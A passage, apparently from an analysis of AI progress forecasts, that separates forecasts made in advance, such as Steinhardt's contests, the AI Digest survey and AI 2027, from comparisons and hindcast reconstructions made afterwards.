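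Steinhardt's contests, the persuasion tournament, the AI Digest survey, the expert panels, *AI 2027* and Cotra's January predictions were all forecasts made in advance. The tournament's two simple rules, Cotra's figures of 43 and 54 hours, and the 1.04 grade for *AI 2027* were comparisons made afterwards. Every row of the hindcast table is a reconstruction, though the faster doubling of task length and the compute growth rates used from Gemini Ultra were published before the outcomes. The table's φ of 0.9 is a conventional value applied afterwards, so none of the advance forecasts tests it.
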